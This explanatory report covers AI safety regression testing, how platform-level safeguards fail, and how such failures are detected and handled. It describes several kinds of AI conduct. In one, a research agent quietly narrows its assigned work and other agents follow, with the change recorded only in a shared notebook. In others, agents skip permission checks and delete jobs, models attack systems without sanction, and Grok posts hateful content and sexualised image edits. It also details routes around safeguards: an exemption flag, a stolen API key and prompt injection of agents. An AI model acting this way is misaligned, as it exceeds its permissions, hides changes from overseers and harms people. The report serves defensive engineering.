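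OpenAI's results for a later pair of models also show progress. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safe responses to prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also resisted jailbreaks over several turns better than its predecessor, however many attempts OpenAI allowed the attacker. Its cybersecurity safety scores were about the same. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but it is less likely to have reported only flattering results, since it included some that showed no improvement.

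A developer's approach to safety often lasts from one model to the next. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, unnecessary refusals rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. The Qwen models consistently made few unnecessary refusals. The paper concludes that safety training affects these results more than model size does.

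*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found a similar pattern among four model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant to jailbreaks and Pixtral Large the least, with GPT-5 and Qwen Omni in between. The previous generation had ranked in the same order, so improvements within each family had not closed the gaps between them. The results also depended more on the prompt than on the model, so comparing old and new versions using different prompts could be very misleading.

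These averages can hide a sudden loss of protection in one area, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. They can also hide a change in how a model stays safe. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four families and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors. Its raters counted refusals as the least harmful answers, so a model could score well by refusing often. A newer model that refuses less must answer more of the prompts safely to get the same score.

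Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a report on each of 78 models. The company writes its own tests, runs them on new releases and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. The tracker is therefore better for comparing releases than a public set of questions. For chemical and biological misuse, it measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks with one or several turns.

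| Model | Date of report | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The newest of these three models was the easiest to jailbreak, and its chemical score was about four times as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. But comparing three models from two companies, all released within two days, isn't enough to tell whether either company is improving. That would require scores for each model and its predecessor on the same version of the test. Gray Swan revises its tests, and has already issued a second version of its indirect prompt injection test, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come partly from the revision.

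An attacker making independent attempts would need 12 to have a better than even chance of a chemical jailbreak on Gemini 4 Neon, and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model can also improve on one measure of safety and get worse on another. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models in the company's jailbreak tests. The UK AI Security Institute then ran simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, and GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The model made these attacks on its own initiative, so they don't contradict the jailbreak results, but "safer" is too broad a description of the new model.

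Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means only that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that even a real improvement may leave a model easy to break, and that companies' comparisons with their own earlier models don't show whether a model is secure by any common standard.

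### Testing an update before release

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A safety regression test does the same for safeguards. The company runs the old and new versions on the same requests, including stored attacks, new attacks and harmless requests, and compares the results before deciding whether to launch.

Rerunning stored attacks takes the least effort of any part of testing a new model. The collection can include every jailbreak the company has confirmed, along with public ones that worked on other models. Testers should look at individual results as well as the average. Suppose the old model stops 950 of 1,000 stored attacks and the new one stops 970. The new model may stop 30 attacks that worked on the old one but let through 10 that the old one stopped. Its average is better, but attackers can now use those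 10 prompts, some of which may already be public.

A good result on stored attacks can give false confidence. Developers may have trained the new model on those attacks or close copies of them. Attackers may have designed them for an older model, as in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests. An old collection also can't include methods that depend on the new model's abilities, such as a cipher that no earlier model could read.

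Stored attacks also stop being useful for comparing models once most models resist them. The cloud company Ubicloud tested four models with jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and three resisted every prompt. A buyer can't tell from that result which of the three would best resist a new attack.

The company therefore also needs people or software to attack the new version directly, both with and without its classifiers, and adapt to its responses. In SecureBio's test, every configuration with the classifiers on refused 100% of the requests, so testing only those configurations would have shown no regression in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing the model alone revealed the regression, and testing the whole system showed how much protection users still had.

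Testing an updated model on harmless requests shows whether it has become safer by refusing too much. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts written by biologists with doctorates. It separately measures how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many harmless or borderline ones it answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless or borderline ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of them and refused almost the same share of hazardous prompts, so a test that used only hazardous prompts would have missed a large improvement.

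The company should decide which results will block a launch before it sees the scores. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can argue that a bad result is unimportant, or that better results elsewhere make up for it. A useful rule sets a separate limit for each serious kind of harm, so that better refusals of fraud can't compensate for worse refusals about biological weapons. The tests also need enough prompts. If a model gives dangerous answers to 1% of a certain kind of request, a test with 200 such requests has about a 13% chance of finding no dangerous answers. The GPT-4o case is a reason to let experienced testers stop a launch too, because they may notice a problem that no test covers.

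Businesses that build on someone else's model need their own tests, because the developer doesn't know their tools, documents or system prompts. Zang advises them to specify an exact model version instead of accepting whichever is newest, and to try a replacement on a sample of real traffic in a test environment before switching. He also recommends comparing how often the two versions refuse requests and how often they use sensitive tools.

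The safeguards around a model can change while the model version stays the same, so a business using the model may get different protection without changing anything itself. Between early October and early November 2026, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous BioTIER prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced the drop to a change in how often the API blocked requests, which indicates that the developer had altered safeguards outside the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had earlier risen from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a classifier.

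## What happens to safeguards when the platform around the model changes?

A company can lose a safeguard without changing the model or the classifier, because engineers often change the software around them for reasons unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone told him they had got around a company's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

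### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block biological misuse. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to a model and judge its replies to provide training data. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026. The Next Web, citing that report, wrote that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

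The cause was a flag, a label in the software that marks a request for special treatment. Anthropic meant it only for internal use, where researchers sometimes need to see what a model does when nothing blocks it. But traffic from the feedback platforms also carried the flag, so the software treated tens of thousands of outside workers as if they were Anthropic's researchers.

When a classifier detects something harmful, it normally blocks the exchange and marks it in the records so that a person or a slower system can review the conversation later. The internal-use flag turned off both the blocking and the marking. The conversations stayed in storage, but nothing distinguished the dangerous ones from the millions of harmless ones. If the flag had disabled only the blocking, reviewers would have started receiving marked conversations from the feedback platforms in May 2025, and someone would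 probably have asked why the model had answered them.

Anthropic had planned for some exemptions, but not for this one. In October 2024, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a page that Anthropic (2023) has updated many times, included a plan to give some partners adjusted safeguards. To compensate for the weaker safeguards, the company would first investigate how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be.

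Anthropic had not vetted the 50,000 workers itself but relied on screening by the vendors that employed them. It now says many of those vendors could not have stopped even the least capable attackers it plans for, who are individuals or small groups with limited resources. It also concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

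### What Anthropic's review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had to search for misuse without the marks its classifiers would have left. It instructed another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in everything people had typed into the platforms during the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Anthropic then set aside the ones it could explain.

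| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations contained potentially dual-use information, meaning it could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

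That is probably right, because very few people try to build biological weapons and most contractors were just doing their jobs. But the review is weaker evidence than its numbers make it seem, mainly because of how it handled red-teaming. Anthropic believes that an attacker could have got in through a red-teaming job, yet it left most of the red-teamers' transcripts unread. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and five of those 378 came from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one in three chance of including any of the five. Even then, the reader might not have noticed, because an attacker who planned to keep the answers would ask the same dangerous questions that red-teamers are hired to ask.

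The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful requests. Attackers have often disguised requests well enough to get past classifiers, and a disguise that worked on Anthropic's ordinary classifiers might also have worked on Sonnet 5. But someone who found that nothing was blocking their questions would have had less reason to disguise them.

Anthropic also finds it reassuring that most of the conversations were short, since it assumes that making a weapon would take weeks of help. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of about 2,660 each. Many contractors therefore had regular access for long enough to ask dozens of questions, and someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. thezvi also disputes the assumption, arguing that a person who already has most of the necessary knowledge may be stuck on one step, and a single good answer could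 be enough to get past it.

### Why Anthropic revised its February rating

The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now says the risk at the time was low, which is one level higher.

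The review had found no misuse. The revision came about because the February assessment had left out part of the platform. In Anthropic's words, quoted by The Next Web, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The assessment had relied on bug bounties, red teaming and searches for public jailbreaks. These methods test the safeguards on the routes that customers use, so even months of testing might not have revealed that those safeguards were absent elsewhere.

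Anthropic had noted in February that there was no known public universal jailbreak. That also looks less reassuring in hindsight, because 50,000 people had not needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, though they would still have faced the model's trained refusals. By the standard of Anthropic's 2025 safety case, this was like a universal jailbreak that lasted eleven months, although only contractors could use it and there is no sign that they knew about it.

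The discovery also made Anthropic less confident about the rest of its platform. It wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same Risk Report describes at least one other such issue. Anthropic had set up filters to keep certain transcripts of AI misbehaviour out of its training data, but the filters were misconfigured, and for several generations of models nobody noticed that they were failing to remove the transcripts.

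Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. That makes it hard to know whether Anthropic's platform had more gaps than others or Anthropic searched more thoroughly.

### The stolen key

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key and used it to access models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities.

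The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview could be reached through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which would let someone run a copy) or reach customer data or Anthropic's core networks.

Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but it began only when the tip arrived. For weeks before that, Anthropic did not know that the contractors had the key. The exemption also made the theft worse, because the key gave the contractors access, through the feedback platforms, to a powerful model without the biological classifiers that would have been running at an ordinary entry point.

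Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably didn't work on biological weapons, but worries more about distillation, or training another model on the stolen model's answers. A distilled copy could keep some of the original's dangerous abilities without any of its safeguards.

A safeguard Anthropic uses against distillation has also failed on part of the platform. When a Claude model works as an agent, it writes short passages between its actions, and another model could learn a lot from them. Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase many of these passages more briefly before customers see them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that a bug made the paraphrasing less effective on one of the routes to Fable 5 for a few days after the model's launch.

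An attacker could also exploit someone else's exemption without stealing a key, by using prompt injection to hijack an exempt customer's AI agent and set it to work on a weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give anyone meaningful help. It reasons that criminals already have a strong incentive to hijack agents for ordinary work, because they would get free use of expensive models, and that ordinary agents are far more numerous and easier targets than exempt ones. Since nobody appears to have built such an operation on a significant scale, it is probably hard to do. This argument is sensible for common criminals but less convincing for an attacker who needs to hijack only one agent, and it assumes that someone would have noticed a successful operation.

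### Old instructions that nobody had checked

A few lines of text can remove a safeguard. AI agents often start by reading an instruction file, and these files can stay in use long after the people who wrote them have forgotten them.

An Anthropic employee once gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent followed old instructions to start other agents with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which lets an agent act without asking for approval. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use or covering it with automated offline monitoring, and it wasn't monitoring the new agents either. One of the new agents deleted many jobs running on the computers. As ai.rud.is points out, the agents were discovered because of this damage.

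Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. This was an accident and not misuse, but it would also have helped an attacker that forgotten text had removed one safeguard and that the one that should have recorded the consequences was missing.

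xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had a much more public failure of this kind. On July 8, 2025, the account that its chatbot Grok uses to answer people on the social network X posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. In a public apology on July 12, xAI attributed this to a change in code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares a request before the model receives it. The company stressed that the underlying language model was not the cause.

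According to xAI, engineers made the change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and it was active for 16 hours. It unexpectedly added discarded instructions to the ones Grok normally received. These told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. xAI identified these lines as the cause by experimentally removing different parts of the instructions.

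On X, anyone could summon Grok into a thread full of extremist posts. The instruction to match the tone of a post then led it to answer in the same spirit, although none of the lines told it to express hatred. The same instruction might be harmless in an app where people ask for help with homework. xAI said the lines had caused Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values.

This explanation fits what happened but may be incomplete. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on July 8. Outsiders can't tell how much each set of instructions contributed.

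xAI had already tightened its control over Grok's instructions two months before. In May 2025, after Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation and had circumvented the review process. It promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, began publishing Grok's prompts and said it would set up a monitoring team to work around the clock. These measures concerned deliberate edits to the prompt. In July, the text came in through a change to the surrounding code, so a reviewer who read only the prompt file could have missed it. To catch such a change, a reviewer needs to see the complete text that reaches the model after all the software has added its parts.

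### A feature that creates a new kind of misuse

In late December 2025, X made it easy to use Grok to edit pictures on the network, including those posted by other people. Users didn't need permission from the person who had posted a picture or anyone in it. They soon began asking Grok to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok often did so and publicly posted the resulting pictures, some of which showed children.

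People had used other software to make such images for years, but the feature removed most of the work. Users no longer had to find a special tool, save the photograph and upload it, because the victims' pictures, the editing software and the audience were all in one place. A test of the image model alone could have measured how often it followed requests to undress people in test photographs, but not what happened when millions of people could use it on each other's pictures.

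The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated these figures from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The group has been in a legal dispute with X, and its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear. The total also includes images Grok made from scratch, not only altered photographs of real people. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, Grok would have produced about 300,000 sexualised images in 11 days.

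The company fixed one entry point at a time. On January 9, 2026, people on X began receiving replies from Grok saying that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Journalists found that people could still do so without paying in the Grok app and on its website. Charging for the feature did little to make it safe, though it made users easier to identify. On January 14, X said it had added technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. By then, authorities in several countries had opened investigations.

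The January 14 restriction was closer to what the feature needed at launch because it addressed the harmful use directly. Before Anthropic released its tool for operating a computer, its evaluators foresaw that spammers might use it. It was at least as easy to foresee that people might abuse an editing button on a social network full of photographs of real people.

### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI published the statement *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, after cases in which people had turned to ChatGPT during acute mental-health crises. The company said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die,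 but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages over a long time.

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as the system can supply. At the start, it has little to go on except its training and standing instructions. After several hundred messages, these compete with a very long record of the conversation, including everything the model has already agreed to. The Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaks exploit this, and a person in distress can produce a similar effect without intending to.

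Long conversations would be riskier than short ones even if the model's safeguards never weakened. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous reply to each message on a sensitive subject. Over 200 such messages, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the chance per message rises as the conversation continues, the total is higher. In a test made up of single questions, the same model would reply safely 99.9% of the time.

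Conversation length therefore depends partly on platform design. Without introducing a new model, a product team can raise the maximum length, give the model access to earlier conversations or encourage people to return to the same conversation. Each of these changes can take users further from the conditions in which the company tested its safeguards.

In August, OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people during long sessions. Later that month, it said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and studying how to make them work across several separate ones. It also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and said it was adjusting their thresholds. In September, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason for longer before answering, whichever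 model the user had chosen. This fix relied on the platform's routing software, which could send a difficult conversation to a model that followed safety rules more consistently.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated version of GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. That is a good result on a hard test, though OpenAI designed the test and decided what counted as a reliable answer. It also leaves room for failures among ChatGPT's very many users, so the other measures still matter.

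### Safeguards that are on by default

Most of these failures resembled ordinary software faults. Either a safeguard depended on someone remembering to include it, or an exception spread further than its author intended. Engineers can make both less likely by changing the system's default behavior.

The simplest rule is that every request goes through the classifiers unless someone has specifically exempted it. The company places the classifiers in shared software that all traffic passes through on its way to the model, instead of asking each product team to connect them. New entry points then have the safeguards from their first day, and a team that wants to remove them has to request an exemption. If the software can't determine which rules apply to a request, it uses the strict ones.

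Anthropic has adopted this principle in its computer security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes setting the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than usual. Those controls would address the case of the deleted jobs, where nobody had deliberately decided to remove the permission checks.

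Some of the changes followed three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. An outside company's test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration. It now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, keep API keys outside the test environment and check the configuration before every evaluation.

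Its advice on writing prompts for these tests is also useful more generally. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone changes the platform's configuration to allow access, whereas the claim about access becomes false. In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

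Some people still need exemptions from the defaults. Red-teamers have to test models without classifiers, and some biologists have legitimate questions that a classifier would block. The company can limit the damage from each exemption by restricting it to one classifier and to named people or a particular project, so that a virologist's exemption doesn't also permit malware. The "internal use" label described where traffic supposedly came from, and any system that attached it received the same privileges. If the exemption had been tied to verified people, 50,000 contractors would have been much less likely to get it by accident.

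An exemption can also have an end date. If Anthropic's flag had expired every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, before the company discovered the gap in April. Anthropic's 2024 security plans already included temporary access, with the fewest permissions necessary, for people working with model weights. Exemptions from classifiers could follow the same rule. Expiry dates would also make stolen keys less useful, because a thief would lose the exemption when it expired.

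Renewal is useful only if the person who approves it looks at how people are using the exemption. An engineer who sees "internal use: renew?" will probably click yes, but would be more likely to investigate if the request showed tens of millions of exchanges from people outside the company. An exemption can also lapse in the middle of legitimate work, so the system should warn the people using it in advance and turn the classifiers back on if nobody responds.

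The most important rule may be that no exemption can turn off logging. A company can let a classifier examine exempt traffic and store its verdicts without blocking anything, much as Cisco and Anthropic do when they run a new classifier in shadow mode. Researchers would still get the unblocked answers they need. This used to take much more computation, but Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1%. Logging the verdicts would have given Anthropic flagged conversations to review from the start, instead of having to search through 133 million exchanges almost a year later. To protect the logs from mistakes, engineers can put the controls for blocking and logging in separate systems and require a different team's approval to change the logging controls.

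Some customers don't want everything logged. Certain businesses have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, often because they handle confidential information. Anthropic intends to move towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It has already caught several cases this way of someone using a compromised account or key to attack the customer who owned it. ai.rud.is describes this as a standard security argument for keeping records, but says some highly regulated customers may leave. A company could compromise by storing only the time, the account, the classifier's verdict and any exemption in use. This would show whether an exemption had spread, but nobody could go back and read what the model had said.

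These measures take engineers away from other work. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. During this effort, Anthropic still overlooked the test environments that caused the July incidents, because it had concentrated on its own systems and the environments belonged to someone else. It had overlooked the feedback platforms for a similar reason, since outside vendors supplied and vetted the workers. A default setting protects only the traffic that passes through the software where it is set, so the company also needs a complete list of the routes to its models, including those that its contractors and testers run.

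## How does a company learn that a safeguard has failed, and how do product teams report it?

When a classifier stops running, the model keeps answering, and most users notice nothing because their requests were harmless anyway. The company can't rely on them to complain within minutes, as customers do when an online shop's payment system breaks. It has to look for failed safeguards deliberately, and an employee who finds one has to know whom to tell.

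Some of the best published advice on detecting and reporting failures comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running. The advice is about outages, but much of it also applies to safeguards.

### Scheduled test requests

The most direct check is to send a request that a classifier ought to block and see whether it does. A program can do this every hour at every entry point. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the failures Anthropic disclosed that August, recommends running such tests regularly and treating the safeguard as broken if even one test request gets through. For that rule to work, the company has to choose requests that a working classifier reliably blocks. If it used typical harmful requests instead, a working classifier that catches 95% of them would let one in 20 through, and engineers would soon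 learn to ignore the warnings.

The program also has to check the classifier's verdict in the logs. If it checks only the reply, it can miss a failed classifier, because the model may refuse the test request on its own.

Reliability engineers call this black-box monitoring because it examines the system from outside, as a user would. Rabenstein (2016) warns in slides for a reliability engineering conference that test requests may differ from real traffic and that rare failures become visible only over a long time.

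Tests of safeguards can also miss failures that affect only certain accounts or a small share of requests. Tests from an ordinary customer account would have missed Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap, because they would not have carried the internal-use flag. If a fault affected 1% of requests at random, perhaps because one server in 100 had old settings, one test request an hour would have a 21% chance of revealing it within a day and about an 82% chance within a week.

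### Alarms on block rates

A company can also count how many requests each classifier blocks and raise an alarm if the number drops. This is white-box monitoring, which uses measurements from inside the system.

Suppose that a classifier blocks 20 requests on an average day, and one day it blocks none. If blocks occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting such events. With an average of λ blocks a day, the chance of exactly k blocks is:

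P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

For λ = 20 and k = 0, this gives e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million. Chance is a very poor explanation, so someone should check whether the classifier is running. They could check after only 12 hours without a block, which would have a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

Partial failures are harder to spot. The table shows what would happen if the company set the alarm to go off on any day with ten or fewer blocks.

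| Invented situation | Average blocks a day | Chance of an alarm on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier works normally | 20 | 1.1% |
| It misses a tenth of the traffic | 18 | 3.0% |
| It misses half of the traffic | 10 | 58% |
| It has stopped | 0 | 100% |

This setting would cause about four false alarms a year. It would probably reveal the loss of half the traffic within a couple of days, but it would be almost no help in detecting the loss of a tenth of it.

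Blocks are also less independent than the formula assumes, because one person may send several harmful requests in a row. If the 20 daily blocks came from an average of four people who sent five requests each, the chance of a day without any would be e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. That would happen six or seven times a year even if the classifier were working properly. Counting the accounts that trigger the classifier, instead of the requests, would give a more accurate estimate of how unlikely a day without blocks is.

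For a safeguard, a simple alarm followed by an immediate test request is probably enough, without elaborate rules for weekends, holidays and product launches. The test can show whether the quiet day has an innocent explanation. *Monitoring your data center like a Google SRE* reports that Google's reliability engineers generally keep their alarm rules simple, because complicated ones produce too many alerts in systems that change constantly, though they make an exception for unusual patterns in the rate of users' requests.

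This kind of alarm would not have caught Anthropic's classifier gap, because the number of blocks on the human-feedback platforms had been zero from the start.

### An inventory of entry points

To find a safeguard that never ran, a company needs an inventory of every entry point, with the safeguards that should run there, any exemptions and the person responsible. It can then look for entry points with traffic but no blocks. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse about 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic. At that rate, the 133 million exchanges on the feedback platforms would have produced about 66,500 blocks. Contractors don't use the model as customers do, so the real figure might have been quite different, but zero blocks would have been very hard to explain if the classifiers had been running.

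A list of entry points that people maintain by hand soon goes out of date, and a team that forgets to add a new entry point to the list is also likely to forget its classifier. Building the list from the records of the servers that run the model is safer, because every request has to reach those servers. If they answered a million requests from one source and the classifiers examined only 980,000, someone needs to account for the other 20,000. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests a similar check, in which a separate service records each task before letting it through and software later compares the records at both ends.

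An inventory can still include safeguards that don't work. It would have listed Anthropic's training-data filters as present even though they were misconfigured, so companies need to test each safeguard on the list separately.

### Reading a sample of conversations

In a sampled review, people or AI models read some of the recorded conversations, whether or not a classifier flagged them. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for.

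A measurement can look normal while the work behind it changes. This happened in an Anthropic experiment where several Claude agents produced data for safety research, though no safeguard against misuse failed. One agent became uneasy about inventing new ways to make models misbehave, so it decided to only refine existing techniques and recorded the decision in a notebook that all the agents shared. Others followed its example. The automated scores continued to look normal, and the researchers learned what had happened only three days later, when someone noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook.

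Random samples are much less useful for finding rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, reading 1,000 at random gives about a 1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require reading about 300,000. Companies therefore use models to do most of the reading.

Even a large search can be too narrow. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during security tests. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a letter, Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there were others (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached* reports a fourth incident, which happened in January but which Anthropic did not discover until August.

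Anthropic wants to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The company is not close to this, according to thezvi.

### Complaints and tips

Users are good at noticing and reporting failures that bother them. They complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days, and they complain when a classifier blocks legitimate work. But someone who wanted a forbidden answer and got it has no reason to report it. Complaints therefore give a company plenty of evidence that its safeguards are too strict, but very little that they fail to stop misuse.

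Anthropic runs programmes for outside researchers who find jailbreaks, and it has an email address where users can report safety problems. Tips from outsiders can reveal what monitoring missed, as happened with the API key that contractors took.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* observes that in the failures Anthropic disclosed, the systems meant to detect problems were almost never the first to do so. Someone usually found the fault while investigating something else. The criticism is fair, but public reports exaggerate the pattern somewhat because they are unlikely to discuss at length a fault that an alarm caught within an hour.

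### From an engineer's report to a repair

A hypothetical case shows how an internal report should work. A product engineer is testing a new feature that summarises documents. She sends a request that the biology classifier should block, and the model answers it. A classifier that catches 95% of such requests occasionally misses one, so she tries two different requests, and the model answers both. If the misses were independent, that classifier would miss three in a row only once in 8,000 tries. She then finds no classifier verdict in the log for any of the three requests, which shows that the classifier is missing rather than weak.

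A product team's report should give the entry point, the time, the model version, the request IDs and which safeguard verdicts are missing. It should leave out the harmful text, because many people may read it.

She also has to choose where to send the report. Anthropic (2026) lists three internal channels on its Transparency Hub: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its safety commitments. A report of a missing biology classifier belongs in the emergency system, because in the forum it might wait behind less urgent suggestions, such as clearer warning messages.

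Next, someone rates the severity. PagerDuty's *Incident Response*, a guide from a company that makes software for alerting engineers, defines a major incident as one that needs a coordinated response from more than one team. Almost every missing classifier meets that definition, since the product, trust and safety, and infrastructure teams all help fix it. Severity levels then separate the urgent cases from the rest. At this stage nobody knows whether anyone has exploited the gap, so the rating has to depend on what the classifier was meant to stop, how many people can use the feature and how long the gap has been open.

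Google's *Incident Response* advises engineers to declare incidents "early and often" and to set up a clear line of command with defined roles. One person, the incident commander, takes charge. According to Google's *Managing Incidents*, the commander's most important responsibility is to keep a live document on the state of the incident, ideally one that several people can edit at once. When a safeguard has failed, this document should also record when the failure began and ended, because investigators will need those times to search for misuse.

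The commander first tries to contain the problem, even before anyone understands the cause. Engineers often do this by rolling back to the previous version, which Google Cloud calls the reliability engineer's "fire extinguisher". In this example, rolling back the model would not help, because the fault is in the route. The commander should turn off the new feature or send its traffic along the old route. Engineers then connect the classifier, repeat the three test requests and add them to the hourly schedule. Meanwhile, investigators run the stored conversations through the classifier to see what it would have blocked.

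After the repair, engineers write a review called a postmortem. Google starts writing immediately after an incident and examines how to improve detection, coordination and communication as well as the technical fix. Its *Incident management guide* warns that outages tend to recur and accumulate if nobody deals with their causes. Google also insists that postmortems be blameless, assuming that everyone involved had good intentions. That assumption suits the engineer who forgot to connect a classifier, and people are more likely to admit mistakes when they don't expect punishment. But a safety team also needs a separate process for deliberate violations, like those of the contractors who took Anthropic's API key.

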